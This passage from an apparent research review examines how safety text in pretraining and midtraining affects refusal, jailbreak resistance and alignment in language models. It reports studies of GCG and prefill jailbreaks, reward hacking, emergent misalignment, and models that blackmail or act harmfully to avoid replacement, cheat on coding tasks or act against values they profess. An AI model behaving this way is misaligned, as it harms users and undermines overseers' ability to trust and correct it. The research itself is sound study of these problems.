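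Toxic language is also a different problem from compliance with dangerous requests. To test compliance, Li and colleagues used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a request. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both the clean model and the model trained with 10% toxic text. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other.

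Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied refusal directly, in models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 for harmfulness and tried three main interventions:

- **Rewriting.** Another model rewrote moderately harmful documents to keep the facts and explain the danger. A postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains it to a child.
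- **Refusals.** The most harmful documents became dialogues in which someone asks for help with something harmful and the other speaker declines and says why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles of moral education.
- **Tags.** They inserted a warning marker at random positions in harmful documents, equal to about 5% of the length.

Every model then had the same post-training, which included refusals, followed by fine-tuning on GSM8K. The researchers measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. It was near zero for all the models before the mathematics fine-tuning. Afterwards, it varied widely:

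| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without any harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the first two rows differ by only 5 points, and restricting the corpus to the safest documents also removes much other information. The improvement from the second row to the last is much larger.

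Adding the tags reduced the rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers used tags only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. They attribute this gap to timing, but the 8% model also appears to have been trained on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education, which had already reduced the rate to 20%.

### Starting the interventions at 0%, 20% or 60%

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that received the same interventions at different times. Each model had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. One had rewritten documents, refusals and tags from the start. Two others trained only on safe documents at first, then switched to the modified data after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth never switched. A later start here therefore means a longer period without harmful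 subjects, whereas in most studies of timing it means a longer period of ordinary web text.

The best starting point depended on how the model chose its words. In ordinary decoding, the model picked each token at random from the ten it considered likeliest. The alternative, called SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half that the model thinks are most likely to be followed by the warning marker. These were the safest starting points in each test:

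| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe documents was the least safe of the four, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' result. The differences were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues give the best starting point in that test as about 20% in one place and as either 0% or 20% in another, so the advantage of waiting until 20% must be slight. Their results suggest that starting at 60% is too late for a model that someone will fine-tune again, but they don't support a simple rule that earlier is better.

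They suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can connect safety text to what it knows, and that safety text introduced too soon may teach it only shallow cues. SafeBeam depends instead on a reliable link between the marker and harmful content, and a model that sees the marker throughout training has more practice with it. Linear probe results fit this second idea, since the probes separated safe from harmful documents best in the model that had tags from the start. Neither idea explains why SafeBeam resisted the GCG attack better with a later start.

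An earlier start also means more safety text. The modified data covers all 600 billion tokens with a start at 0%, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the amount can't be the whole explanation because the models with more safety text weren't consistently safer. That follows only if more safety text always helps. In the experiments with 4chan posts, more toxic text helped up to about 10% and then helped less, even though the timing didn't change. A similar optimum for safety text could produce the pattern they found. They measured random variation by sampling each model's answers five times, which leaves out differences between pretraining runs.

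Models that started on safety text later knew fewer facts. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was 12.7% when safety text entered at the start of training, 10.0% when it entered 20% of the way through, and 5.8% when it entered at 60%. The model trained only on safe documents scored 6.0%. The models that started early probably learned many of the additional facts from the rewritten documents. Average scores across seven benchmarks differed much less, ranging from 35.6% to 37.2%. With ordinary decoding, the models that started early were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

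### What the last 500 million tokens change

Lu and colleagues studied the end of pretraining. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: general web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, followed by direct preference optimisation on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness.

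To separate how often a model refuses from how much refusal it loses, they define refusal erosion. If R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses,

refusal erosion = R(after supervised fine-tuning) − R(after the next stage)

After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. Their scores on instruction following and general benchmarks were also within about a point of each other, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer either. Preference optimisation then reduced refusal by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Refusal fell by 37.8 points in a seventh copy that skipped the extra 500 million tokens, so continued training on any text may have helped a little.

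Protection depended on the kind of text. Mathematics and the alternative web pages gave none, and discussions of AI behaviour gave almost none, even though those discussions contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did. The safety text's protection therefore can't be explained by practice with the wording of refusals. The synthetic educational text gave partial protection, which the researchers don't explain.

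The order test mentioned earlier used two more copies, with safety text and the alternative web pages as the two blocks. Their refusal erosion, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests was:

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web pages | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The copy trained on the safety text first did about as badly as the copy trained only on web text, or worse. Training on 500 million tokens of other material was enough to remove the protection. BeaverTails shares prompts with the sources of the safety text, but the same effect appears on the other two sets, which barely overlap with the safety text.

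Reinforcement learning had a similar effect to preference optimisation. Lu and colleagues rewarded the web-text and safety-text copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web-text copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text copy lost 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, they lost 18.2 and 10.5 points respectively. Neither task involved harmful requests, so the loss of refusal was a side effect. In Pythia-1B, a different model of the same size, preference optimisation removed 25.3 points of refusal after web text and 10.5 after safety text.

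The protection shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. It was 9.1 points when they followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three repetitions. After 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect but 5 million gave almost no protection, so the amount relative to earlier training seems to matter.

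But the benefit could be smaller for the fully trained model partly because that base model was already more robust. After preference optimisation, its web-text version still refused about 85% of harmful requests, compared with about 57% for the version made from the early checkpoint.

The safety text also preserved refusals of requests that the model should have answered. On a set of mostly harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the safety-text copy kept 13.5 points more of its refusal than the web-text copy, compared with 3.1 points on AdvBench. A classifier found little difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety text therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, more than an ability to identify harm. In Pythia-1B, the two copies refused harmless prompts equally often, so the extra refusals may not be inevitable.

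Safety text also lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by 0.9 points. Tice and colleagues include such losses, along with the work of implementing a method, in a "safety tax" that makes developers less likely to adopt the method.

Lu and colleagues couldn't identify the mechanism. Preference optimisation changed the weights of the two copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety text hadn't simply made the model harder to change. They repeated only the later stages with different random seeds, and apparently ran the 500-million-token training just once for each copy.

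### Teaching a model to judge its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested whether a safety habit needs to appear in pretraining, post-training or both. They divided documents into passages of about 100 words and used a small classifier to judge the safety of each one. After each passage, they inserted a short safety reflection that labels it "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", the reflection also names the type of harm, and the end-of-document marker follows. A model trained on this text learns to check what it has just written and to stop if it is harmful.

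They argue that even a perfectly filtered corpus isn't enough, because a model can infer harmful answers from harmless facts. To test this, they invented a medical world in which certain drugs cause certain outcomes. They counted it as safe to warn that a drug causes heart failure, and as harmful to name such a drug to someone who wants to cause heart failure.

Researchers removed every harmful statement from pretraining and taught the model to refuse harmful questions. The model still gave the correct harmful answer 30.6% of the time when they supplied the first word of its reply, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated these answers but also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

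This seems to conflict with the finding that models can't reverse facts. But the pretraining text also included sentences that mentioned drugs and outcomes together without a causal claim, and some of these may have put the outcome first. The model had also seen many safe facts stated in both directions.

The main experiments used models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The figures show how often the models complied with harmful requests under two attacks. In the first, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the second is GCG:

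| Stage with safety reflections | Attacker starts the answer | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Post-training accounted for most of the improvement, and reflections in pretraining helped only when post-training included them too. Yet before any post-training, the reflections had lowered the base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%. Fine-tuning on answers without reflections then apparently removed this benefit. The high learning rate in fine-tuning may have contributed. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, it matched the pretraining peak and was 25 times the rate that Lu and colleagues used for the same stage.

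Models with reflections in both stages were also better at recognising harm, flagging 91% of unsafe answers compared with 80% for models that had reflections only in post-training. The broader range of text in pretraining probably helped, but these models also saw far more reflections in total. Li and colleagues didn't test whether adding the same number of extra reflections in a later stage would have worked as well. They suggest that adding reflections only to the last part of pretraining might keep much of the benefit at a lower cost.

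Models trained with reflections in both stages and those trained with them only in post-training were about equally robust to fine-tuning on mathematics. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the habit of reflecting disappeared faster in the models that had learned it only in post-training. These tests assumed that the developer controls the fine-tuning, mixes in about 30 examples from the model's original supervised fine-tuning and adds a marker that prompts the model to begin its answer with a reflection. Anyone who can download a model's weights can leave those measures out. Without them, the compliance rate of models trained with reflections in both stages rose from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

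Li and colleagues also criticise Maini and colleagues' approach, in which tags can appear before the harmful passage they refer to and are fully effective only with SafeBeam. They found the model trained that way refuses too much. For example, it declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare. It also scored 13% on a test of following instructions, compared with 27% for their own model without reflections. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem on their set of harmless requests.

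### How "start early" and "finish with it" can both hold

Sam and colleagues' results favour introducing safety text fairly early, while Lu and colleagues found that it had to come last. Both can be true because the two groups varied different things. Sam and colleagues varied when the safety text began but always continued it to the end of pretraining, so all three models that received it were still training on it in their last 500 million tokens. Lu and colleagues changed only what the model trained on at the end, and in one of their runs the safety text stopped before the end. A developer who starts early and continues to the end of pretraining would be following both results.

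The other experiments on early exposure have the same limitation, in that none shows that a model stays safe if it trains on safety text early and then trains for a long time without any. Korbak and colleagues kept their markers in the data until the end of training. Feng and colleagues trained every model on the music corpus again after pretraining. Reflections in pretraining protected the model against attacks only when fine-tuning used them too.

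Lu and colleagues also do not show that early safety text always loses its effect. They used 500 million tokens of it in a single block, whereas Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents alone came to about 100 billion tokens. The effect of exposure on that scale might last through a final stretch of training on ordinary text. The outcome measures differed too. Sam and colleagues counted how often a model complied after fine-tuning on mathematics, while Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal declined during preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

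Late safety training can also last without any early exposure. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained finished base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families on about 200 million tokens before post-training. Each base model wrote its own training data, with correct answers to guide it. For every prompt, harmless or harmful, it wrote a document setting out the goal, relevant facts and possible consequences, followed by reasoning and an answer. A larger model discarded poor examples.

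In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, this reduced the attack success rate from 25.4% to 4.9% and raised the average score on general tasks from 70.3 to 77.1. The models largely kept their safety after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without safety data. After fine-tuning, they were also safer than comparison models that Zhao and colleagues trained using the methods of Maini and colleagues and of Tice and colleagues.

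The amount of safety text was tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a modern model, and based on Lu and colleagues' measurements, it should have had almost no effect. The results may differ because the texts taught different things. Zhao and colleagues' examples included complete refusals in conversation format, which taught the behaviour directly. Lu and colleagues left that to supervised fine-tuning, which was the same for every copy, and measured only what the earlier text added. The minimum amount of safety text that has an effect probably depends on how closely the text resembles the behaviour the developer wants to preserve.

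Researchers would need to vary when safety text first appears and when it stops, while keeping the total amount equal, to separate the effect of starting early from that of finishing late. One model could be trained on it only in the first half of pretraining, another only in the second half, and a third throughout at half the concentration. In a further set of models, pretraining could end with the same block of safety text, so only the earlier exposure differed. All the models would then need the same refusal training, followed by the same mathematics fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

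## When text about AI enters training and how models then behave

Pretraining corpora contain a lot of text about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers warning that advanced systems may deceive their developers. If most of the AIs a model has read about lie or resist being switched off, the model may behave that way when told that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or seeking power.

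The proposed mechanism starts with ordinary next-token prediction. A model trained on many statements such as "AI systems hide their goals from testers" learns to predict that AIs do this. When a prompt says "You are an AI assistant", the model continues the text as it predicts such a character would. It has then applied a general statement about AIs to itself without seeing an example of an assistant hiding its goals in conversation. Researchers call this out-of-context learning because the statement appears in the training data and not in the prompt.

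A base model has no fixed character and can continue text in the voice of a doctor or a pirate. Its behaviour as an assistant therefore depends partly on the text about assistants in its training data. The alignment prior is the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows as an assistant, and it is the starting point for post-training.

### Removing and adding text about AI

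Tice and colleagues measured the alignment prior with 4,174 questions that each offer one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or make it loyal to the current model while appearing to comply. They asked each question in four wordings and with the options in both orders.

For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and acted well, and about as many in which it acted badly. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect extended beyond the scenarios in the training text.

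The researchers also built a keyword filter that removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", and any that mentioned an intelligent machine together with a negative word such as "kills" or "deceives". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, including harmless material such as a report on a public meeting about military ethics.

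The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action:

| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% negative documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% positive documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding positive documents worked much better than removing natural text about AI, and the improvement carried over to the held-out questions. The negative documents had a small effect on the article questions and none on the others.

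The benefit of filtering is less certain than it looks in the table. Every question was asked with its options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, as would a model that guesses. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so part of its 45% rate may come from that bias rather than from anything it learned about AIs.

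Filtering also had the side effect of raising the base model's scores for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy on a personality test, compared with the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues think the filtered data contained too little about AI systems for the model to learn clear expectations of them, and that this pushed its answers towards chance.

In a further experiment, the researchers added about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the scenario documents did. This may be because much of the fiction is plot and scenery, but the scenario documents also closely resembled the test.

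### The same documents throughout, in midtraining or in the last 1%

In their main runs, Tice and colleagues mixed synthetic documents into both pretraining and midtraining. They compared the resulting models with others that saw such documents only in midtraining, or only in 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining after midtraining. Half of those 1 billion tokens were synthetic documents and half were repeated midtraining data. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

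These are the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions:

| Synthetic documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Positive, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Positive, last 1% | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Negative, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
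| Negative, midtraining only | 500 million | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Negative, last 1% | 500 million | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Adding the documents later moved the base models further in both directions, even with only about a tenth as many documents. The concentration of documents and the learning rate also differed. Synthetic documents made up half of the last 1%, compared with about a hundredth of the data in the other runs. The learning rate for that stage rose back to three quarters of its pretraining peak before falling to zero, which gave the documents more influence.

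After post-training, adding positive documents only in the last 1% worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The gap of 2 percentage points means little because it comes from single runs, and it disappeared when a system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless (9.4% and 9.3%). On the held-out questions without that prompt, the rates were 12.6% and 9.6%, compared with 29.2% for the model trained without synthetic documents.

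But the effect of late exposure survived post-training less well than the effect of exposure throughout training. Misaligned choices rose by 14 points in the model that saw the documents in the last 1% of training and by 18 in the midtraining model, compared with 4 in the model that saw them throughout. These figures are approximate because the prompts changed slightly between the two measurements. The result resembles that of the experiment with music and chemistry, where early exposure helped a skill survive later training. Here, though, the model that saw the documents throughout had also seen eleven times as many of them.

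Tice and colleagues suggest that misalignment rose because the safety examples in post-training covered dangerous user requests and toxic language but included little about deception or power-seeking by the AI. That could explain why all three positive models got worse, but not why adding synthetic data only in midtraining led to worse results than adding the same number of tokens in the last 1%. The difference in concentration may have contributed to that gap, as may chance.

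After post-training, the model that saw negative documents throughout training made fewer misaligned choices than the model with no synthetic documents, but the model that saw them only late made more. Tice and colleagues compare the first result with the 4chan experiment, in which some toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. The difference in dose could also be responsible, because the model exposed throughout training saw 5.5 billion negative tokens and the model exposed late saw 500 million, and no model was trained with those amounts swapped.

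Adding positive documents somewhat reduced general ability. The average score on seven benchmarks after post-training was 49% without them, 45% with them throughout, and 47% with them in either late stage.

### Alignment elasticity and narrow fine-tuning

Post-training might only hide an alignment prior that later training would expose. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ji and colleagues on alignment elasticity, the tendency of a model to resist further training and revert to behaviour it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that this tendency gets stronger with larger models and more pretraining data.

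Fine-tuning both models on unrelated data would test this. If elasticity holds, the unfiltered model should drift from 35% misaligned choices back towards its base model's 45%, and the model with positive documents in the last 1% of training should drift from 15% towards its base model's 1%. Elasticity would therefore help or hurt a developer depending on whether the base model's alignment prior is good or poor.

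Tice and colleagues found no such drift when they fine-tuned post-trained models on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. The models generally stayed at the level they had reached after post-training, which is evidence against elasticity for this behaviour and this kind of fine-tuning. Models trained without the positive documents also stayed where they were, so the result does not show that those documents made models unusually robust.

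Training on positive documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on positive documents throughout.

Other researchers have tried using documents to counter a specific cause of emergent misalignment, with conflicting results. A model that learns to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored, can become misaligned in other ways. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated this effect in 2025 with documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on documents after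 post-training did not prevent it. That experiment trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 200 million tokens of text presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on about 340 million tokens of the positive documents from Tice and colleagues. A second trained on the same amount of negative documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then trained on reasoning tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.

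The effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like them:

- **Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues.** The positive copy was the most aligned and the negative copy the least. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook questions.
- **Conversations.** The positive and negative copies scored about the same on all but two tests, and neither did worse than the copy with no extra documents. The positive copy was less likely to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the negative copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
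- **Tasks for AI agents.** Tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and to cheat on impossible coding problems. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

The conversation results don't fit easily with a simple version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis, in which training on text about bad AIs makes a model behave badly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. Most of the conversation scores improved during reinforcement learning, although that stage included no safety training.

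The experiment is not a direct replication, because the two studies differed in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| When the documents appeared | Throughout, in midtraining or in the last 1% | Only between pretraining and post-training |
| Synthetic tokens | 5.5 billion or 500 million | About 340 million |
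| Other text in the same stage | At least half | None |
| Post-training | Instructions and preference pairs, with some safety data | Reasoning, with no safety data |
| Reasoning before an answer | No | Yes |
| Tests | Mostly two-option questions | The same questions, conversations and agent tasks |

The documents' share of the training data probably differed even more than their number of tokens. OpenAI does not give the size of its pretraining corpus, but if it were 10 trillion tokens, 340 million would be about 0.003%. The late documents in the smaller models made up 0.09%.

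Either the reasoning training or the small dose could therefore explain the weaker effect on the shared questions. The results on agent tasks don't contradict Tice and colleagues, whose models were too weak to attempt such tasks. OpenAI suggests that the effects of exposure from the start might last better through reinforcement learning, but it tested only documents added late in training.

### Equal doses early and late

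Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared early and late exposure at equal doses. They added comments to ordinary web documents rather than adding documents about AIs. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant to follow, and had a language model write the short comments from the point of view of an assistant with those values. A special marker for the assistant's voice preceded each comment. The comments averaged 53 tokens, appeared in about 10% of documents, and totaled 2.7 billion tokens.

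The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the comments from the start, while another trained on them only in midtraining. For the latter, the researchers repeated the surrounding documents to give the comments context, but calculated the loss only on the comments in this second pass. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens. They then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations written in the assistant's new voice.

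Early exposure gave better results on values. In moral dilemmas that tested how an AI would act, the early model chose the risky, misaligned option 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than a model trained without any comments. The early model also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. These advantages were only about 4 and 7 points in models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may underestimate the benefit of starting early.

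Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The model with late exposure resisted them as well as the model with early exposure, or slightly better. This agrees with the experiments in which safety text at the end of pretraining helped models keep refusing such requests.

Minder and colleagues also tested what survived fine-tuning on chemistry. All the models became less aligned in the dilemmas and on the constitution, but those with early exposure remained more aligned than the rest. The models also became less resistant to jailbreaks, regardless of when they had seen the comments. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples during the chemistry training largely prevented the losses in both alignment and jailbreak resistance.

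The early values reached the finished assistant only if post-training used the same voice. When post-training used ordinary answers, the early model lost most of its advantage in the dilemmas. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate. It must have learned to do so in pretraining, because a model without the pretraining comments never cited the article.

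This is the cleanest comparison of how timing affects values, but it does not completely isolate timing because the late model trained on the comments in a more concentrated form and while the learning rate was falling. Each model came from a single run, and the researchers scored the probability it assigned to each answer instead of evaluating its free-form responses.

The results still help explain why late documents worked so well for Tice and colleagues. Those documents described choices much like the ones in the test, and even the held-out questions had the same format and similar themes. Late training may be enough to teach a model what AIs do in familiar scenarios, but it may need exposure to a wider range of text to learn values that apply to unfamiliar situations. No experiment has tested this explanation by comparing models given equal amounts of the same scenario documents early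 or late in training.

### How a middle stage changes what fine-tuning teaches

Documents about AI can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a developer's document describing how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the desired behaviour.

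In their simplest demonstration, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie and expressed other opinions about cheese. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese conversations were consistent with either value, and the earlier documents influenced which one the model adopted.

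A more practical test placed models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced. It can leak information or put an employee in danger to prevent this. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents about why an AI should not cling to its own survival, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
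|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5 and 10 to 60 for Qwen3. But Qwen3 also reached almost zero misalignment without the documents when it was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning. For that model, the middle stage made fine-tuning more efficient but wasn't necessary to reach that result.

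The benefit may come from the content of the documents rather than the stage at which the model sees them. The main comparisons are between midtraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations. They don't include a model that received the same documents mixed into ordinary fine-tuning, or the same explanations rewritten as questions and answers. Without such a control, a developer can't tell whether explaining the spec before fine-tuning works better than explaining it during fine-tuning.

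The stage's place in training is also less clear than its name suggests. One of the models in the email test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been through ordinary post-training when Li and colleagues trained it on the documents and then on the new alignment examples. In at least that case, they tested a late intervention on a finished assistant rather than one in the middle of base-model training.

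Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They argue that documents about American values could make a model more pro-American directly, without changing what it learns from the cheese conversations. If T is the share of answers that favour the value, the effect on learning is the difference between two gains:

[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

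A positive result means the documents had more effect when cheese conversations followed them. Of twelve tests (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no reliable effect. For Llama, the result was +0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability, the latter too close to zero to count as an effect. The method can therefore change how a model generalises, but it does not do so reliably.

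Baines and colleagues then tested how easily later examples could override the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew to increase profit. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other. Every copy then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

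Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced the charter model's rate of following the charter to 13% and the profit model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew to 46%. In conversation, however, the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change in its decisions.

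Midtraining gave more protection in the email test. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. With 20% contradictory examples, the rate with the documents rose to 67%, about the same as before any alignment training.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a version of the crew task with Gemma-4-26B-A4B, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning without written reasoning came next instead. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter but then picked the cheapest crew. As in OpenAI's experiment, the models retained information from the documents but did not consistently act on it.

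In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The improvement shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that showed those two rules in use with general descriptions of them. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from worked examples in the documents, which a developer could also supply in fine-tuning. Most of these results come from single runs in an invented setting, and the researchers expect that AI companies have better methods.

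### Filtering text about AI and restoring it later

A developer might want to keep text about AI out of pretraining to improve the alignment prior, then add it later so the model still learns about AI. The direct test would be to train one model on the full corpus and another on a filtered corpus, then train the second model on the removed documents during midtraining or continued pretraining. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

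In the nearest comparison, Tice and colleagues added positive synthetic documents to the training data of both filtered and unfiltered models. When the documents came in the last 1%, the filtered model made misaligned choices 11.9% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for the unfiltered model. With the prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered model did worse, at 12.4% compared with 9.4%. A model that had read almost nothing about AI could therefore still learn from late documents how an AI should behave, and filtering beforehand gave no consistent advantage.

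Restoring the filtered natural text during midtraining would be harder than adding a small set of synthetic documents. The filter removed 46.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, nearly as many as all of midtraining contains. A developer would have to devote most of midtraining to text about AI, make midtraining considerably longer, or restore only some of the removed text.

Negative synthetic documents raised misalignment after post-training when they appeared only at the end, but not when they appeared throughout. If natural text about badly behaved AIs has the same effect, a model first trained on it late could end up less aligned than one whose data was never filtered. But the removed text is far more varied than the synthetic documents, and much of it is ordinary technical writing about machine learning, so its effect could be much weaker.

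## Filtering hazardous knowledge from language models and relearning it

Several groups have filtered a scientific subject out of a model's pretraining data, fine-tuned the finished model on that subject, and measured how much text it needed to match the score of an otherwise identical unfiltered model. They count a matching score as recovery, although two models with the same score may still know different things. Nobody appears to have done the same with text about AI.

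The main reason for these experiments is that some developers publish their models' weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor requests and block dangerous ones. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't recall the copies or stop people from training them further.

### Why unlearning is easy to reverse

A developer could pretrain a model on everything and then try to remove the hazardous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. One common method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Write h(x) for the activations that a middle layer produces on a text x, and h₀(x) for those of a frozen copy of the original model. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimise

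|h(hazardous text) − cu|² + α|h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)|²

Here u is a random direction, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector. The second preserves how the model processes harmless text. Circuit breaking, another method, makes the activations for hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction.

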